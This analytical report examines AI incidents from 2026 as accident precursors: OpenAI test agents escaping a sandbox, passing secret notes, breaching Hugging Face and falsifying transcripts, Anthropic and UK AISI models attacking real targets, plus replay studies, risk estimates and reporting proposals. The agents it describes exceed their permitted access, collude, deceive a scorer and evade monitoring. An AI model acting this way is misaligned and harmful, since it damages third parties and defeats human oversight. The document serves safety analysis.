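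### The path from a test to another company's servers

The path began with an agent that could not complete its task by permitted means. This was common. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Five barriers stood between such an agent and an outside company:

- a network block that kept agents off the internet
- separation between runs, so that agents could not help one another
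- monitoring that would alert staff
- staff who could stop the test
- the outside company's own security.

The first two barriers were less independent than they looked. Agents in many runs installed software from the same internal package store, which had its own route to the internet, so an agent that misused the store might get past both barriers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time | Barrier that failed | Response |
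|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach the internet through the store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None: the network block held | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in the store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Separation between runs | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | An internal team, at around this time | Network block | None reported |
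| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the store, and a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network | On-call staff, who noticed the scanning | The store's access controls | Staff investigated but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the store crash | Incident responders, who found that agents controlled it | The same access controls | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
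| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Network block, separation and monitoring | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security and OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | The store's access controls again | Staff stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

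The breach's starting date is slightly uncertain. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The technical report dates the first attempt to reach the internet to 8 May, but also records agents writing a file to the store on 20 April.

### May: a near miss, then a failed barrier

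The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May was in training, not in a hacking test. OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it had no way to open. After searching at length for a solution, the agent tried to get online through the package store. The attempt failed, so this was a near miss in which a barrier held.

It would have been easy to overlook. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused on models that helped its staff write code, and less on training and testing. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own.

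By 26 May the network block had failed too, and this time an internal team noticed. It saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. Its list of events suggests that nobody closed the route, because agents were still making outside connections through the store on 4 June.

This was the best chance to prevent the breach. Two barriers had failed, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of both failures, and 46 days remained before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

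CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from 16 September, reports that researchers who reviewed the activity found agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, which makes the May events look even more like precursors. OpenAI had already disclosed some of this activity, saying that on 13 and 26 May, agents with permission to browse the web had used Hugging Face credentials they found exposed online. The company said the activity on 26 May came from unrelated research, and that it had no evidence of a connection with the July breach.

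A precursor does not have to cause the later accident. The Davis-Besse event of 1977 did not cause the accident at Three Mile Island, but it mattered because operators at another plant could make the same mistake. Similarly, OpenAI's agents had shown in May that they would use other people's credentials to get what they needed from Hugging Face.

### June: an alert during a hacking test

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning of the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.

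In the responders' defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm during one is easy to dismiss, like the frequent alarms in the control tower at Washington's airport. But the responders had also worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Neither belonged in a test whose agents were supposed to work alone.

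Stopping that run alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July. A fuller investigation could have helped more. OpenAI reports that it did not find evidence that agents had taken over the store until 5 July, eight days after the alert.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is fair for the note of 12 May, which would have meant little to anyone who came across it, but it is less convincing for 27 June, when staff understood much of what the agents were doing and still let them continue.

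### July: a repair and a restart

Staff discovered the takeover partly by luck. The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and staff found the unauthorised administrator account while restoring it. Agents that generated less traffic might have kept control for longer.

OpenAI then took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. It brought a clean copy online on 6 July. However, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

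The repairs therefore fixed one software flaw but not the conditions that had led agents to look for it. Many agents still had impossible tasks, and they still shared a store where they could leave messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC and had a new message board by that afternoon. They had found a different flaw, which OpenAI could not have known about, though it did know that agents had used the store to get out before.

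The earlier failures may also have made the later ones more likely. The research model's agents had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch. During one of the training runs behind the research model, such probing became more common and unauthorised communication became more serious. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the model that it could use the store as a message board.

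Nuclear analysts rarely face this problem, because one generator's failure does not train other generators to fail later. The problem gives AI developers a strong reason to act on precursors quickly, since a model may learn from an escape route for as long as the route stays open.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. On 17 July, four days after it ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

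On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into the company's own systems. This alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have made the connection without OpenAI's help.

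Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says the new system would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

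This would be a clear improvement, but an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach. Another of the company's changes deals more directly with how staff respond to alerts. When the monitors raise a serious alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

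### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

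Once one agent found a way into Hugging Face and shared it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to take part, so the 700 failures were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task but expected it to help the group. An analyst who had multiplied the chance that one agent would misbehave by the number of agents, as if each decided alone, would have badly misjudged the danger.

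METR also gives a different motive from OpenAI, which describes the breach as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

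About a fifth of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out that it missed subtler changes. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once for reasons nobody has explained. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so its security is the only barrier known to have worked as intended.

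### The limits of that investigation

The investigation produced a lot of evidence about the agents but little about the warnings, so OpenAI is the only source for who at the company knew what, and when. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement limited the researchers to seven questions, all about the models, the test or the agents' behaviour. METR saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps from the preceding days. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims.

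OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment for the analysis, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Readers can reasonably trust the report's figures more than its choice of emphasis.

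Even the figures depend partly on AI, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read and the researchers delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

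Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, but METR reports that they clearly told agents to use only the software flaw specified in each task. Government investigators may learn more about the company's decisions. Sabin reports that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

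### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents in its own records, the earliest from April, which neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed. The incidents came from six test runs involving Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was in fact open. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a network block, whereas Anthropic's models found none in their way. Each model was supposed to break into a fictional target, and each ended up attacking a real one:

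- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
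- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models also responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs, but that did not make it stop. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this because the research model was the newest, but acknowledged that three isolated incidents cannot establish a trend.

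As accident precursors, these incidents had fewer working barriers than OpenAI's. A simple connection check before each test, or someone watching the logs as the tests ran, could have exposed the fault. Anthropic did stop all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, after seeing signs that models might have reached the internet, although by then it had OpenAI's example to learn from.

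### Were they operational failures?

Anthropic first viewed these as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It argued that the models had followed their instructions and had understandable reasons to think the real systems were part of the exercise.

This explanation is partly persuasive, because the models' instructions were false. But a wrongly open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real company.

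The most important criticism came a month later from Anthropic itself, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them go on believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

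The fourth incident, from January, supports the operational part of the explanation but doesn't excuse the models' behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so analysts should treat them as related events. The January date also means that the logs had contained a warning for about seven months before anyone found it.

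### A cause the companies may share

Sabin reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Similar events at three companies suggest that the causes may not be specific to any one of them. One possible cause is impossible tasks. At OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both early agents in May had also needed files they could not reach. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task is solvable before they begin.

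Flawed tasks can also do damage during training if a model earns rewards for cheating on them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the breach, because Anthropic trained its model only on flawed tasks,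 while OpenAI's model had learned from a much wider mixture of tasks.

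## Estimating how close an AI incident came to catastrophe

People who read about the Hugging Face breach disagreed over whether it was a large step towards catastrophe or just a badly isolated test. For a reactor, the NRC would answer this question by calculating a CCDP, the chance of core damage given the failures that occurred. There is no equivalent score for AI incidents, so the first answers came from expert judgement.

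### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the breach, gave the best-known estimate. In a personal post in late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as the newsletter Platformer reported.

Cotra compared the breach with cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests of its own work or open a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects to fool a scorer, and some experimented with falsifying their own records. Cotra thought that another jump of this size might lead agents to try hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a group of agents running inside an AI company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to find it, and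 then gradually gain control as the company, and later governments, handed more work to AI.

Some readers took Cotra to be predicting a takeover within six months. Cotra then updated the post to explain that the six-month forecast covered only the first step toward a takeover, that the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment. Cotra called the rest of the path plausible.

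Other readers saw poor engineering. One asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on computers with no connection to the internet or to one another. Another suggested that the agents were only trying hard to finish a task, and that messages and concealment had turned out to help. Ramesh (2026) had reported a similar criticism in July, in *When the sandbox won't hold*. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said OpenAI had relied on a judgement of the model's intent from the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds.

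These critics are probably right that better isolation would have prevented the breach. But Cotra's main concern was what the agents were trying to do, which isolation would not have changed. An agent that deceives people only because deception helps with its task can still do great harm if the barriers around it fail.

The bigger problem with the 50% figure is that it treats distance along a path as a probability. Someone who needs six sixes in a row and has rolled three is halfway there but has only a 1 in 216 chance of rolling the other three, while someone halfway across a sound bridge will almost certainly reach the other side.

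The invented nuclear plant described earlier is another example. If a storm cuts its offsite power while one generator is broken, two of the four steps to core damage are complete. The chance of completing the other two is 1 in 10 if the second generator has the same defect and 3 in 1,000 if it doesn't. Nobody knows how many steps lead to an AI catastrophe.

Cotra's forecast about rogue deployments is more useful than the percentage because researchers can check it by testing the most advanced agents at the end of February 2027.

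### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had studied rogue deployments before the breach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asks whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started one. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted its evidence under three headings:

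- means: what harmful actions the agents could take
- motive: whether they might attempt such actions
- opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them robust enough to survive a serious effort to remove them.

The evidence included the 44 incidents in METR's register, which bear most directly on motive because nobody had designed the situations to provoke misbehaviour. METR also compared the incidents with what a minimal rogue deployment would have required, and marked those that came close in severity. Surviving a high-priority effort to shut the deployment down appeared well beyond anything the agents had shown.

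This is the closest AI equivalent of the NRC's threshold for a precursor. METR first named the accident, then asked how close each incident came to it. But it did not give a probability, so one reader might take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 50%.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The July breach fits that expectation, since hundreds of agents attacked another company and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended. But those agents were working inside tests that OpenAI had started, so they had not yet shown that they could keep themselves running.

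The companies also had some control over the evidence. A company with alarming results could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also remove private details from the public report, though they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026.

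### Borrowing methods from engineers and statisticians

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed applying the nuclear industry's methods to AI more directly, through a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. An assessor starts with a list of a system's features, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. The assessor then traces paths from each feature to possible harm, and works backwards from harms to the features that could cause them. For each path, the assessor chooses a band for likelihood and another for severity, and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

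This makes disagreements easier to find. If Cotra and a critic both used it, they might discover that they agree about what agents will attempt and disagree only about whether companies would notice. But the bands for steps that have never occurred still come from judgement, whereas a nuclear analyst can look up how often a type of pump fails.

Statistics can help when a behaviour is measurable but rare. A developer may test a few thousand prompts and see no dangerous answers, then receive millions of prompts from customers. In 2025, a team led by Erik Jones at Anthropic estimated, for each test prompt, the chance that the model would give a dangerous answer, even when that chance was far too small for the answer to appear in a few tries. They found that the highest of these chances rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so they could extend the pattern to many more prompts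 than they had tested.

The team tested the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. It could forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the team had tested, and most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The ETH Zurich researchers aimed for about the same accuracy with their simplified reactor models.

The forecast holds only if customers' prompts resemble the test prompts. It is also harder to apply to an agent that works for days than to a single answer, because the agent can misbehave in many ways that nobody has thought to measure.

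### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

One advantage of studying AI incidents rather than reactor accidents is that researchers can repeatedly restart a copy of the AI model from a saved point in the incident and count what it does. Nobody can repeat the fire at Browns Ferry 100 times to see how often workers save the core. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, restarted a model this way after its own tests went wrong.

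In July 2026 UK AISI was testing seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. On 28 July its security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, but the agents' misconduct had begun on 25 July.

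In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, which anyone can propose changes to. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

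UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Code review exists to catch bad changes, so the maintainer's refusal was partly the result of good design, but it was also lucky that the agent had chosen a careful maintainer.

The institute knew how many times it had run its agents, which is rare in AI incidents. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

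If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt only partly explains the rule-breaking, since agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

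### Replaying the attack

The institute published the results of its replays on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the internet was real.

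The model resumed its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of its commands, so the model could not harm anyone. The researchers ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of added information. A replay counted as an attack if the model prepared for, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

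With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, however, it continued to attack in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, its true rate of attack in that situation was probably at least 88%. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Facts about the victim therefore made no visible difference, while a direct prohibition prevented most attacks. In July the institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The replays suggest that an instruction would have helped, but the prohibition failed 12% of the time, so other safeguards are needed as well.

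Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this bias comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they had too little information about the training to be confident.

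### Rates for other models

To test whether the attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
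|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

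The last column affects how reassuring a low rate is. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a better route or a more capable successor could lead to attacks. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three-quarters of its runs reached the text limit before the test ended.

These rates are conditional because every challenge began with a summary of several failed attempts. This takes the failures as given, just as a nuclear analyst sets a broken generator's chance of failure to 1. The rates do not measure how often an agent in ordinary use gets into that position.

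### When the model recognises a test

Models sometimes worked out that the challenges were artificial, which could distort the rates in either direction. The test would overstate the danger if a model attacked only because it concluded its victims were simulated, and understate it if a model behaved better than usual because it suspected researchers were checking its conduct.

In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included the correct statement that its command results were fabricated. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to apply to real systems, though the attacks still broke its instructions.

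The newer Claude models raise the opposite doubt, that they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Claude models attacked far less, but they also considered this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

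The July incident provides a check on Mythos 5 from outside the laboratory, because the model attacked a real person. Its belief that the person was simulated does little to excuse the attack, because in the replays it kept attacking after receiving strong evidence that the person was real. Models can also mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of the company's internal traffic showed signs of a model believing it was in a simulation.

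### A simple event tree

An event tree for an agent that leaves its test environment could start with an agent that cannot solve its task by permitted means. A catastrophe would then require every step in this table:

| Step | Evidence from 2026 | Can analysts estimate its probability? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries something outside its task | 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs at UK AISI, and the simulated challenges | Yes, for particular models and tests |
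| It reaches the internet | OpenAI's block held once and later failed; UK AISI allowed access, and Anthropic's partner left it open by mistake | Barely: nobody has published the number of attempts |
| Staff do not stop it in time | UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all acted after agents had reached outsiders | Barely: the cases are few, and successful early stops may go unreported |
| The target's defences fail | Hugging Face's failed at first; the open-source maintainer's held | Not for the most dangerous targets |
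| Agents set up a deployment that people cannot remove | METR's judgement that agents could not do this in early 2026 | No |
| That deployment causes a catastrophe | Arguments such as Cotra's | No |

On the fourth step, *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that nobody knows what a similar group of agents would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. Hugging Face had a security team that could mount an emergency response, but a smaller organisation might not have one.

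A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the missing data matter. Take an agent like Mythos 5 that already has internet access, with a 0.21 chance of going beyond its task. Suppose that the chance of staff acting too late lies between 0.3 and 1, and the chance that the target's defences fail lies between 0.05 and 0.5. For the last two steps together, suppose that informed people's guesses range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The lowest and highest results are:

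0.21 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000000003

0.21 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The estimated probability that the incident would have led to catastrophe ranges from 3 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. At a nuclear plant, an event at the top of that range would count as a significant precursor, while one at the bottom would not count as a precursor. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last two steps, so even a million more replays of the first step would hardly narrow the range.

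The steps also share causes, so an analyst can't multiply their separate probabilities. If a model concludes that its victims are simulated, it is more likely to attack and its written reasoning is more likely to look innocent to a monitor, so the first and third barriers can fail together.

Separate runs can affect one another too. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems in July used keys that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had left in a shared store. Like the accounts left online during UK AISI's tests, those keys made a later failure more likely. An event tree that covers only one run would not show that effect.

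Even an incomplete tree allows comparisons. If the probabilities of the later steps stay the same, halving the chance that an agent leaves its task halves the risk by this path. The tree also shows which experiments would be most valuable. For example, developers could let agents try to set up a rogue deployment inside a sealed copy of a company's network and measure how long staff take to find and remove it.

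### How quickly the estimates go out of date

A nuclear plant may use the same type of pump for decades, so a failure rate from ten years ago can still be informative. AI models change much faster. In the simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks was 200 times lower for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from no attempts in 500 runs with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6 Astra. An analyst who applied the old figures to the new models would have greatly overestimated the rate for Mythos 5.1 and greatly underestimated it for GPT-6 Astra.

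The barriers change as well. After July, UK AISI began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and decided to require staff to justify internet access each time. Its July record is therefore a poor guide to how its next test would go. The NRC ties each score to one plant on one date, and an AI score would similarly have to be tied to a specific model, set of safeguards and date. Developers would need to repeat the replays for every new model, using fresh scenarios if the model has learned to recognise the old ones.

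## What incident records can show about a developer's safety claims

Incident records are more useful for checking particular safety claims than for estimating the overall risk. Nobody can say how close the 2026 incidents came to catastrophe, but it is much easier to find out whether a company's test environments were sealed, whether its staff noticed an escape, and what they did next.

### Writing the prediction down first

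To test a safety claim, an analyst writes down what the incident record should look like if the claim is true and if it is false, before reading the record. The order matters because a company can make almost any event fit its claim afterwards. It can cite an escape that its monitor caught as evidence that monitoring works, and dismiss one that an outsider caught as too minor for the monitor to flag.

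For the four kinds of claim that developers make, the predictions might look like this:

| Claim | What the record should contain if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Our model does not attack outsiders | No attacks in tests that gave it the chance | An attack |
| Our tests are sealed | A failed attempt to connect to the internet before each test | A model that gets online |
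| We would detect an escape first | Alerts to staff soon after each escape | A call from the victim |
| We would act on a warning | A halted test, or written proof of a false alarm, after each serious alert | A serious alert, followed by hours of further testing |

Take the third claim. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that it is false. After talking to security engineers, the analyst estimates that outsiders would notice an escape first 5% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Then a customer reports an escape that the developer had missed. Bayes's rule gives the new probability that the claim is false:

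(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

A single event has raised the analyst's suspicion from 20% to about 71%. If the developer's staff had noticed the escape first, the suspicion would have fallen only to 12%:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

A success is weaker evidence than a failure because even a developer with poor monitoring would be the first to notice half of its incidents. It would take four successes to cancel out one failure. A second report from an outsider would raise the suspicion of poor monitoring from 71% to 96%, but only if the two failures had separate causes. If the same broken monitor missed both, the second report adds much less.

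The answer depends on the 5% and the 50%, so the analyst has to choose them before the event. Otherwise, someone who wanted to defend the developer could decide afterwards that outsiders notice first 30% of the time even when monitoring is good. The same event would then raise the suspicion only to 29%.

The result also depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is that a developer notices its own incidents before outsiders do, the July breach counts against OpenAI, because Hugging Face noticed it first. Anthropic would score four successes, because its own staff found all four of its incidents, even though one had gone unnoticed for about seven months and staff began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. A better claim would include a time limit, such as detection within a day.

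### Incidents as events that weaken a claim

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes making a similar comparison compulsory. Before releasing an advanced AI system, developers would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. They would support a general claim, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with narrower claims they can test, such as that it cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws.

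An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency could investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their procedures.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its system cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. It then discovers that someone is using the system for coaching on how to attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to report this even if no power was lost.

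Ortega argues that this definition is easier to apply than the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. An on-call engineer who knows nothing about water treatment may be unable to judge whether an attack on a treatment plant could plausibly cause a disaster, but could more easily compare the event with a sentence the company wrote months earlier. Nuclear rules already work roughly this way. In 2024 the owner of a Connecticut plant notified the NRC that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was about to melt.

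The main weakness of Ortega's proposal is that a developer that makes fewer safety claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega admits in a footnote that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. If one of these were a claim about cyber risk, a customer's use of the system to write malware would weaken it even if the developer had never mentioned malware.

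Broad safety claims bring back some of the vagueness Ortega wanted to remove. A developer could argue that one piece of malware doesn't make the overall cyber risk unacceptable. Ortega also doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim before the developer has to report it.

The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the breaches of 2026, which happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. That extension now looks necessary, and the definition suits it, because a model that gets online during a test the company declared sealed has weakened that claim, regardless of intent or harm.

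### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

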